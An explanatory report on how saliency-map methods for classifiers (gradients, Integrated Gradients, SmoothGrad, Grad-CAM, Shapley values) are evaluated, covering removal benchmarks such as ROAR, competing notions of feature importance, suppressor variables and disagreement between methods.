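# What Saliency Evaluations Should Measure, and What ROAR Measures

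## What does a saliency map show, and why is it hard to check?

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each part of a model's input, meant to measure how important that part was to the model's output. For an image classifier, which takes in a photograph and returns a label such as "gazelle" or "fireboat", the map has a score for every pixel. People mostly view it as a heatmap in which bright areas mark the pixels that supposedly mattered. For a text classifier, each word gets a score. Researchers call each part of the input a feature and its score a feature attribution. A saliency method is a procedure that produces these scores.

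Engineers use saliency maps to debug classifiers, and a doctor might use one to find the part of a scan behind a model's diagnosis. Dozens of methods now produce these maps and they often disagree, so benchmarks are meant to help users choose. One benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), tests a method by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and training new models on what is left. Researchers still disagree about what ROAR's scores mean, beginning with what the maps themselves are.

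### Four ways to make a map

The image classifiers discussed here are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic steps controlled by millions of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's labels match the ones people gave to a large set of example photographs. The weights then stay fixed. Given a new photograph, the network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score as the label. Saliency methods work on this trained network, one photograph at a time.

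The **gradient** is the oldest of the four methods below. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a simple case. If the class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each pixel's weight would give its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it well. The weights in that approximation are the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the rate for every pixel. For colour images, the paper uses the largest absolute value among a pixel's red, green and blue channels.

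A gradient can miss a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without *x*. Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of everything (for photographs, usually a black image). The method moves from the baseline *x′* to the real image *x* in a straight line, collects the gradient all along the way, and multiplies by the distance each pixel has travelled:

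$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the network's output for the class and *i* indexes the pixel values. The scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called completeness. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives *x* a score of 1.

**SmoothGrad** (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) tries to reduce the speckle in gradient maps of photographs, which tend to have bright pixels scattered about for no visible reason. The paper found that the gradient at a pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. The method therefore adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient map, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the maps. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked well, and the maps hardly changed beyond about 50 noisy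 copies.

**Grad-CAM** (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. This is the last stage that retains information about where things are in the picture. The layer consists of many small grids of numbers, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and discards negative values. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, so the result is a coarse blob that software stretches to the size of the photograph.

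### One prediction, several maps

Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the difference in grain with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, picks out fine detail such as the cat's stripes, but its maps for the cat and the dog are nearly the same. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) likewise found that maps of the Grad-CAM family were coarse and highlighted similar central regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps were finer and more varied. The choice of method changed that study's result. A quality score for AI-generated images tracked human judgements when it was built on SmoothGrad maps but not when it was built on Grad-CAM maps, although the coarse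 maps did quite well on 32-by-32-pixel images.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much saliency methods disagree. They ran several methods on a trained ResNet-18 network and compared how each method ranked the pixels of the same photograph. On their scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored 0.001 against each other.

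That figure overstates the disagreement a little, since two maps could both highlight the gazelle's head and still rank the thousands of pixels in it quite differently. When Krishna and colleagues compared LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole segments of an image, the agreement was about 0.90. But methods can also disagree about inputs other than pixels. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.35 between the gradient and Integrated Gradients for one configuration of a brain-scan model. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input correlated at 0.96 or more, but these methods are closely related, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

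Much of the disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change at this exact image. Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between this image's score and a black image's score. In the one-input example above, the gradient is 0 and Integrated Gradients gives 1, and each is the correct value of what its method computes. SmoothGrad would also give 0, because a little noise around *x* = 2 never leaves the flat part. Smilkov and colleagues point out that any method that multiplies by the pixel value can never highlight a black ball on a white background, since black is zero. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't highlight the ball either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct,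 because each map has a meaning only relative to the choices built into its method.

That is true, but it doesn't much help someone who has two maps and wants to know what the classifier relied on.

### No answer key

To check a classifier, we can count how often its labels match the ones people have already given the test photographs. A saliency map can't be checked this way, because nobody has a list of the pixels that truly mattered to a given network for a given photograph. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ROAR, observes that anyone who had such a list would not need the map. The field calls the lack of such a list the absence of ground truth, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) still names it as the reason explanations are harder to evaluate than predictions.

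Many datasets include boxes that people drew around the objects, and one can measure how much of a saliency map's brightness falls inside the box. This measures whether the map highlights the object, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that the evidence a model relies on is internal to the model and need not lie in the annotated region. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues have a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients highlights both the butterfly and the leaf under it. The network may have relied on the leaf, since such butterflies often sit on leaves, or the method may have highlighted the leaf by mistake. The box around the butterfly doesn't show which explanation is right. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of had a similar problem, because a strange result might come from the model, the saliency method or the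 test's own changes to the image.

Looking at a saliency map doesn't show whether it explains the classifier's decision, either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the output of several saliency methods with that of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in any picture and has no access to the classifier. The results looked strikingly alike. A crisp outline of a bird can therefore seem to explain the label "bird" even when it was made without the classifier.

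Sundararajan and colleagues responded by abandoning tests and proposing axioms, mathematical properties that any decent method should have, such as completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies. Axioms rule out some methods, but satisfying them doesn't show that a method is good. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a deliberately useless method that gives every pixel the same score and still satisfies several of the axioms in use.

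### Valid for what?

A benchmark for saliency methods is uncalibrated if there are no known correct answers to check it against. Tomsett and colleagues describe what can go wrong using two terms from psychological testing, validity and reliability. A measure is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results.

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of body weight. It shows 72 every time a 70-kilo person steps on it. A scale that gave that person a different number every time couldn't be valid either, so Tomsett and colleagues treat reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient.

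A saliency benchmark's reliability is much easier to test than its validity. Anyone can test reliability, for instance by checking whether the benchmark ranks the same methods in the same order from one image to the next. Testing validity would require a set of maps already known to be correct, just as detecting the scale's two-kilo error requires an object of known weight.

A dieter can still use the faulty scale to measure how much weight they have lost, because the two-kilo error cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another. The scale is valid for measuring weight loss, even though it is invalid for measuring weight. Whether a benchmark is valid likewise depends on what it should measure. For saliency, that means stating what a map is supposed to represent accurately, which this report calls the map's target.

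### Taking features away

Many benchmarks try to make up for the lack of known correct answers by using **removal**. They delete the features that a map ranks highest and measure how much the classifier's performance falls, on the assumption that it should fall if those features mattered.

A network's input must have a number in every position, so researchers remove a pixel by overwriting it. Hooker and colleagues replace its red, green and blue values with the dataset's mean for each colour channel. Other researchers use random colours.

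Either way, the altered photograph is unlike anything in the training set. A difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is tested on is called **distribution shift**, and it makes the result of a removal test hard to interpret. Performance may fall because the important pixels are gone, or because the network never handled photographs scattered with flat dots well. ROAR retrains on altered photographs to try to separate these two causes.

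The opposite error is also possible. Photographs are full of **redundancy**, meaning that more than one feature carries the same label information. A zebra, for example, has stripes on its neck and its flank. Overwriting the neck may not reduce performance at all, even if the network had been using it, because the stripes on the flank identify the zebra just as well.

To say how much a feature tells about a label in the first place, researchers use **mutual information**:

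$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This measures how much, on average, knowing the feature *X* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*. It is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent. The formula uses only the data's probabilities, so it does not depend on any trained network.

### Three targets

Researchers have meant at least three things by an "important" feature. Under model reasoning, a feature is important if the trained model's output depends on it. Under data relevance, it is important if it carries information about the label, whether or not the model uses it. Under human-understandable evidence, it is important if a person would recognise it as a reason for the label.

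People who use saliency maps have reason to care which of these a benchmark measures, because most of them have no better way to choose a method. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate survey, 14 practitioners who had met this problem at work described how they handle it. Half used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite algorithm or the one with the best documentation, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two mentioned measuring anything. The samples are small, but a trustworthy benchmark would be welcome.

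Suppose an engineer suspects that a boat classifier relies on the water, and picks the saliency method that scored highest on a benchmark based on boxes around objects. That benchmark gives high scores to maps that highlight only the boat. If the network does rely on the water, a map that correctly shows this will score badly, so the winning method may be the one least likely to reveal the fault. A biologist may instead want to know which regions of a scan carry any trace of a disease, and a map limited to the regions one particular network uses could leave out most of them. A company that must give customers reasons they can follow may find a scatter of pixels useless, however exactly the pixels describe the network. Even if the benchmark's ranking is reliable, each of these users could need a method other than the one at the top.

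## What could a saliency map be right about?

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show an animal and have a watermark in the corner, and the other half have neither. Three yes-or-no features describe each photograph: *x*₁ is 1 if the watermark is present, *x*₂ is 1 if the animal is present, and *x*₃ describes a background unrelated to either. The label is 1 if both the watermark and the animal are present, and 0 otherwise. A model can label all these photographs correctly using only the watermark. Suppose this one does, so its output is *f*(*x*) = *x*₁. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) cite a real case where researchers used saliency methods to help find a watermark in the training images.

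What should a map highlight in a photograph that has both?

Under **model reasoning**, the map should highlight only the watermark. A feature is important on this target if changing it alone in the input can change the output. Erasing the watermark turns the output from 1 to 0, and erasing the animal doesn't change it. Anyone debugging the model needs to know this, because a classifier that relies on the watermark will fail on animals photographed by somebody else.

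Under **data relevance**, the watermark and the animal are equally important. Either one alone determines the label, so each has one bit of mutual information with the label, while the background has zero. This target suits people who train models in order to learn about the world, such as a biologist looking for genes associated with a disease.

Under **human-understandable evidence**, the answer is the animal, since nobody would give a watermark as the reason for calling something an animal. The map is meant to inform a person who has to act on a prediction. Haufe and colleagues describe a radiologist who trusts a cancer diagnosis after being told that it is based on tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous. They also quote the inventors of LIME, whose example is a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis of flu after seeing "sneeze" and "headache" highlighted. In both cases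 the user compares the map with what they already believe. But a method that always highlighted what people expect would highlight the animal here, and the user would trust a model that had never used the animal in its prediction.

What counts as a reason also depends on what the person asked. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what the maps are for, and points out that fur texture may explain why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" without explaining why it chose "dog" over "cat". The paper argues that benchmarks should start from the user's question. But its own tests still measure whether the map reflects the model, so in the watermark example their results would support the engineer's view.

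### One photograph or all of them

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, separate model from data in a similar way and add a second distinction, between local and global. An attribution is local if it concerns a single input and global if it concerns a whole dataset. It is model-centric if it concerns a particular model and data-centric if it concerns how informative the features are, whatever the model. Combining the two distinctions gives four questions.

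| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-centric** | Which parts of this photograph did the model use? | Which features does the model use across all photographs? |
| **Data-centric** | Which parts of this photograph carry information about its label? | Which features carry information about the label in general? |

Human-understandable evidence has no place in the table, because it depends on what people know as well as on the model and the data.

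Gevaert and colleagues give two reasons why the rows can differ. A model may need only some of the informative features, as with the watermark. It may also use features that are generally uninformative, which they attribute to overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training examples. Using an uninformative feature isn't always a mistake, though, as the suppressor variables below will show. They set out to evaluate methods for the top left cell, and left ROAR out of their benchmark because they place it in the bottom left.

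Mutual information belongs in the bottom right cell because it is an average over all photographs. A saliency map needs scores for one photograph, and Shapley values can supply them for either row.

### Sharing out the credit

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a team earns among its members. Let the members join one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the team's earnings rise when they arrive. The amount may depend on who is already there, so repeat this for every possible order of arrival and take the average. For a set *N* of *n* members, with *v*(*S*) standing for what a subset *S* would earn by itself, member *i* gets

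$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the members and define *v*(*S*) as the output we would expect if we knew only the features in *S*. In the watermark example, the expected output with no features known is 0.5, the average over the collection. It rises to 1 when all the features are known, and this increase of 0.5 is what gets divided among them.

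The model still needs a value in every position, so someone has to decide how to fill in the features outside *S*. Sarpong and Commey describe this as deciding what a feature's absence means, and consider it often the most consequential choice in the whole calculation. There are two main options. The **interventional** version takes the missing features from photographs drawn at random from the whole collection, regardless of what the known features are:

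$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here *x*ₛ stands for the known values, and the capital *X* with a barred *S* for the randomly drawn values of the rest. The **conditional** version (some papers call it observational) draws only from photographs that match the known features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Knowing the background never changes the expected output, so only four cases matter.

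| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Watermark | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 |
| Watermark and animal | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when we know about the animal but not the watermark. The interventional version combines the animal with the corner of a random photograph, which has a watermark half the time. The conditional version uses only photographs with an animal, all of which have a watermark.

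Each feature's score is the average change in the expected output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders. In the interventional column, adding the watermark raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 whether it comes before or after the animal, and adding the animal never raises it. The scores for watermark, animal and background are therefore (0.5, 0, 0), which is the model-reasoning answer. In the conditional column, whichever of the watermark and animal is added first raises the output by 0.5, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the scores are (0.25, 0.25, 0), which is the data-relevance answer.

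The animal's conditional score comes entirely from its correlation with the watermark. If the animal and watermark were both present or both absent in only 90 percent of photographs, with each still present in half, the same calculation would give the watermark 0.30 and the animal 0.20. If they were uncorrelated, the animal would score zero and both versions would give the same scores.

Two qualifications apply to the arithmetic. Conditional Shapley values divide up the model's output, not the label. This makes no difference here because the model is always right, but for an inaccurate model the scores would show which features go with its outputs, including the wrong outputs. Also, both versions compare the photograph with an average one. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of all zeros would compare it with one that has no watermark, and would give (1, 0, 0). The number has doubled, but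 this is also a correct description of a model that reads only the watermark.

### The argument over missing features

SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, helped start a dispute about which version is right. Its inventors defined the values conditionally in 2017, but conditional values are hard to compute, so their software used the interventional version as an approximation. Other researchers then worked on improving the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, objected that the interventional version had been the right quantity. They work through a two-feature case with the same structure as the watermark example, and regard the credit that the conditional version gives to the unused feature as plainly a mistake.

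Their general causal argument distinguishes the real features of an object from the numbers someone feeds into the program. In the world, the animal and the watermark may have a common cause, such as an agency that photographs animals and stamps its work. Inside the computer, the only causal relation that matters is that the inputs determine the output. Setting one input by hand leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. Averaging over that distribution gives the interventional formula, which doesn't require knowing what causes what outside the computer.

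Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and found smaller errors with the interventional version. But the formula they took as the correct answer (a feature's weight times its difference from the average) is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The simulations were therefore very unlikely to favour the alternative, so the support for the interventional version has to come from the causal argument.

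The main reply is that interventional filling-in produces inputs that could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the procedure can combine "marital status = never married" with "relationship = husband". In the watermark example, it feeds the model animals without watermarks, which the collection does not contain. That does no harm when we know that the model is *f*(*x*) = *x*₁. But a real network has not been trained on such inputs, so its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to how it handles real photographs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) therefore proposes ways to estimate the conditional version for complicated data, where hardly any training examples match a given set of known features exactly.

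Giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use isn't always a mistake, either. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods, which can be a proxy for refusing them by race. Suppose a lending model uses the applicant's postcode but not their race. Interventional values give race a score of zero, which accurately describes the program. Conditional values give race credit, which may be what an investigator is looking for, but they require a further model of how the features are related. The paper concludes that both choices have serious problems.

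### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, answered that neither version is wrong and that the choice depends on the application. They first reproduced the disagreement on health-survey data from 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and they deliberately left out body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while conditional values gave it some and lowered the scores of the features the model used.

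"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues for being true to the model with the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. It trains a model on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranks each applicant's features by either the interventional or the observational score, and sets up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is largely expected, because in a linear model the interventional score *is* the change that comes from setting a feature to its average. The example still illustrates the point well, since an applicant who changes a feature the model doesn't use will get the same answer from the bank.

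The opposite case is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, picked at random, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, so it may drop some of the 40. Conditional values give such genes some credit, and ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values.

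However, they found that an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, recovered true genes about as well with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation for the Lasso took six hours. So a biologist may do better to change the model than the saliency method. Neither change can separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. In the watermark example, a perfect data-relevance map still gives the watermark and the animal the same score.

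Later papers have mostly kept this division. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends interventional values for debugging, where an engineer may need to know whether a model depends on weight or on body mass index, and conditional values for revealing hidden dependencies. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) repeats the rule that interventional values explain the model and conditional values explore the data. Technical objections remain. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) argues that even accurately computed conditional values can be manipulated through the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

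### Useful but uninformative

In the watermark example, the model does not use an informative feature. A model can also depend on a feature that by itself carries no information about the label.

Let *z* be the signal we want to recover and *d* an unrelated disturbance. The first feature is their sum, *x*₁ = *z* + *d*, and the second is the disturbance alone, *x*₂ = *d*. The best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *z*. It needs *x*₂ to cancel the disturbance in *x*₁, even though *x*₂ alone carries no information about *z*. Statisticians call such a feature a **suppressor variable**.

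*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical version. A substance in the blood indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. If a saliency map then highlights sex, a doctor may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

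Shapley values don't avoid this, whichever way we fill in the missing features. Let *z* and *d* each be +1 or −1 according to separate coin flips, and take a case with *z* = 1 and *d* = −1, so that *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = −1. Knowing only *x*₁ doesn't tell us *z*, because *z* = −1 and *d* = 1 would also give 0, and knowing only *x*₂ doesn't either. Together they determine *z*, so the conditional values are 0.5 for each feature. The interventional values give all the credit to the suppressor, with 1 for *x*₂ and 0 for *x*₁, which is at its average.

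Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues think that a saliency method should not do this, at least for the purposes people usually have in mind. They propose the **statistical association property**. A method has it if every feature that it marks as important is statistically associated with the label:

$$\text{feature } j \text{ is important}\;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

The crossed-out symbol means "not independent of", so the condition is that the feature has non-zero mutual information with the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that many methods give in a problem of this type with normally distributed noise. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, both versions of SHAP and a simple removal test all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. Keeping only the highest-scoring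 features does not solve this, because the suppressor's weight in the model can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

The 2021 study had already found this by experiment. Wilming and colleagues made images of 8 by 8 pixels in which the class affected two patches on the left, while a disturbance affected the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner contained no information about the class, but a linear classifier could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left. Most of the methods highlighted the upper right corner, and some gave it more importance than the lower left patch, which had signal but no disturbance.

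The Pattern method does ignore suppressors. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. In the suppressor example, the output is *z*, which is unrelated to *x*₂, so *x*₂ gets a score of zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models. It still compares features with the model's output rather than with the true label, because using the label "would explain the task, not the model".

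The watermark example shows how much Pattern still depends on the task. The covariances with the model's output are 0.25 for the watermark, 0.25 for the animal and 0 for the background. Pattern therefore gives no credit to the background, a suppressor that the model uses, and credits the animal, which the model ignores, as much as the watermark. The association property permits this because it only forbids credit to uninformative features. It also permits a map of (0, 0.5, 0), which credits only the animal. Haufe and colleagues present the property as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

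### Does the model use the suppressor?

The obvious objection is that the model does use *x*₂. If a clerk enters the wrong sex for a patient, the model will subtract the wrong normal level and may give the wrong diagnosis. An engineer investigating that error needs a map that highlights sex, but a method with the association property would leave it out. The 2021 paper by Wilming and colleagues accepts that both features influence the model, but lists only *x*₁ as related to the label. It argues that a map should call a feature important only if it is related to the label, because that is how people will read the word.

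Haufe and colleagues go further and question whether the model is "using" the suppressor. In an example equivalent to *x*₁ − *x*₂, they note that the output is statistically independent of the suppressor, and that intervening on the suppressor would not change the output. This is true if the intervention changes the patient's actual sex, because the level in the blood would change too and the two changes would cancel. But if a clerk changes only the input *x*₂ and leaves *x*₁ alone, the output does change. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between real features and program inputs settles most of this disagreement. The model depends on the input *x*₂, and that dependence keeps its output independent of the patient's sex.

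As a definition of data relevance, the association property has a separate weakness: it considers features only one at a time. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a label that is the product of two independent features. If each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1, neither alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it. Under the association property, neither feature could be called important, so a geneticist using it to look for genes that act only in combination would find none.

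But looking at features jointly brings the suppressors back. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test for diabetes. In their invented numbers, diabetes raises the reading by 40 and each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4, so 100 grams of carbohydrate raises it as much as the disease does. Given a high reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it offers another explanation. So Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes.

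Their solution is to treat the other features as if an experimenter had set them by hand. A blood-sugar reading set this way is no evidence about diabetes, so breakfast has nothing to explain away, and breakfast's score falls to zero. But the calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which data alone generally can't supply. A doctor could draw one for a blood test, but it is hard to see who could do so for the pixels of a photograph.

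Haufe and colleagues describe three people whom no single map can satisfy. A regulator asks whether a hiring model treats applicants unfairly by sex. A doctor asks whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance. A developer wants to delete the inputs that the model doesn't use, so they need to know every input it does use, including suppressors. For the developer, (0.5, 0, 0) is the right map of the watermark photograph and (0.25, 0.25, 0) contains an error. For someone studying which features are associated with the label, the second map is right and the first contains an error. A user who wants to see a recognisable reason would reject both and prefer a map that highlights the animal. None of these people can interpret a benchmark score unless its target is stated.

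## Do those who want the model's reasoning agree on what that is?

Suppose an engineer has settled on model reasoning as the target, and the model is small enough to write out in full:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$$

The output is the sum of the two features, capped at 1. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ measure the striping on a zebra's neck and flank, each from 0 to 1, and the model is a classifier that reaches full confidence once their sum reaches 1. In this photograph both features are 1. How important is each?

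At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is in the flat part, so the gradient is (0, 0). Setting either feature to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients, with (0, 0) as the baseline, raises both features together. The output rises to 1 over the first half of the path and then stays at 1, so each feature gets an attribution of 0.5.

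These statements are all true of the same function, and nobody doubts how it works. The watermark example used a simple definition of model reasoning, in which a feature matters if changing it alone can change the output. By that definition, neither patch of stripes matters here, although deleting both removes the whole output.

### The choices inside a score

So the engineer still has to decide whether to consider one feature at a time or a group, and whether to consider a tiny change or full removal. The scores also depend on the baseline. If we start from a half-grey photograph, (0.5, 0.5), the output is already 1, so Integrated Gradients has no change in output to divide between the features and gives (0, 0). The path matters as well. If we raise *x*₁ all the way before changing *x*₂, then *x*₁ gets a score of 1 and *x*₂ gets 0. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define a method: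 the baseline, the path, how it treats missing features, which altered inputs it considers and what quantity it passes back through the network.

Another choice is which output to explain. A classifier's raw class scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Take a classifier with three classes and a photograph with two relevant features, which add these invented amounts to the logits:

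| | Husky | Shih-tzu | Tabby cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog's muzzle** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Blue eyes** | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The muzzle adds more to the husky logit than the eyes do, but the eyes matter far more to the probability of "husky". That probability is 0.88 with both features, 0.79 without the muzzle and 0.49 without the eyes. Removing the muzzle has less effect because it lowers the shih-tzu logit as much as the husky logit.

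Finally, saliency maps differ in how they treat sign. If a patch of grass lowers the husky logit by 2, a signed map gives it −2, while a map of magnitudes gives it 2, which makes it look as bright as the eyes. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so evidence against the class disappears from its map.

### Why a husky, and not what?

In the same table, which part of the photograph matters most depends on what we want to explain. To explain why the model chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", we can subtract the "shih-tzu" logit from the "husky" logit, which leaves 0 for the muzzle and 2 for the eyes. For "husky" rather than "tabby cat", the same method gives 3 for the muzzle and 2 for the eyes. To explain why the model chose a dog breed at all, we can add the two dog logits, which gives 6 for the muzzle and 2 for the eyes.

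Elisha and colleagues adapt existing saliency methods in this way. They distinguish "why A?" from "why A and not B?", and a fine class such as "sports car" from a coarse group such as "car". They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure only how the highlighted pixels affect the score of a single class, so they propose a metric for each of four other questions. For each metric, they black out the top 10 percent of a map's pixels, then 20 percent and so on up to 90, and record the original model's probabilities at each step. The metric is the area under the resulting curve.

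| Metric | Question | What should happen as the pixels go black |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score | Why B and not A? | A's probability rises relative to B's |
| Class Group Contrastivity | Why A and not the rest of its group? | A's probability falls and the others' rise |
| Pointwise Group Score | Why this group? | The probabilities of its members fall |
| Contrastive Group Score | Why this group and not that one? | The first group's probabilities fall and the second's rise |

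Elisha and colleagues tested two convolutional networks and two transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on three collections of photographs. They took groups of at least five classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and compared five saliency methods on each type of network. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends Integrated Gradients to the network's inner layers, scored highest on all four metrics for every network and collection. With one convolutional network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it scored 25.1 on the first metric, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for Integrated Gradients.

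Three of the four authors had helped to invent the winning method, though that doesn't make the result wrong. Their method came only third on CDROP, an older metric for contrastive questions, and they took this as a sign that CDROP may be faulty. That inference is hard to accept, because without a set of maps already known to be right, the ranking could equally be a sign that the method is worse at contrasts than the new metrics suggest. The design also has a mismatch, since the adapted maps explain logits while the metrics measure probabilities, and the husky example shows that logits and probabilities can rank the same two features in opposite orders.

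The four metrics ranked the methods in almost the same order. The paper doesn't dwell on this result, but it may be the most useful one for anyone choosing a method. Although the user's question clearly changes which saliency map to produce, it made little difference in these experiments to which method should be used.

### What practitioners do when maps conflict

Most users don't specify a question at all. They run a couple of methods from a software package and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues, whose figures for photographs appeared earlier, wanted to measure disagreement as users themselves understand it, so they built their measures from the interviews with data scientists. Four of the six measures compare the *k* highest-scoring features:

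- Feature agreement is the share of these features that the two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement also requires a feature to be in the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement requires it to count in the same direction, for or against the prediction.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two measures compare how the two explanations order any features the user cares about. One computes a rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

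If one method ranks a defendant's prior offences first, age second and time in jail third, and another ranks age first, prior offences second and race third, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is zero.

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, including COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants and a label for their risk of reoffending. On COMPAS, the methods scored higher on feature agreement than on the stricter measures, partly because the comparison used the top five of the seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Disagreement also tended to be greater with more features, and it was at least as great for a neural network as for a simple linear model.

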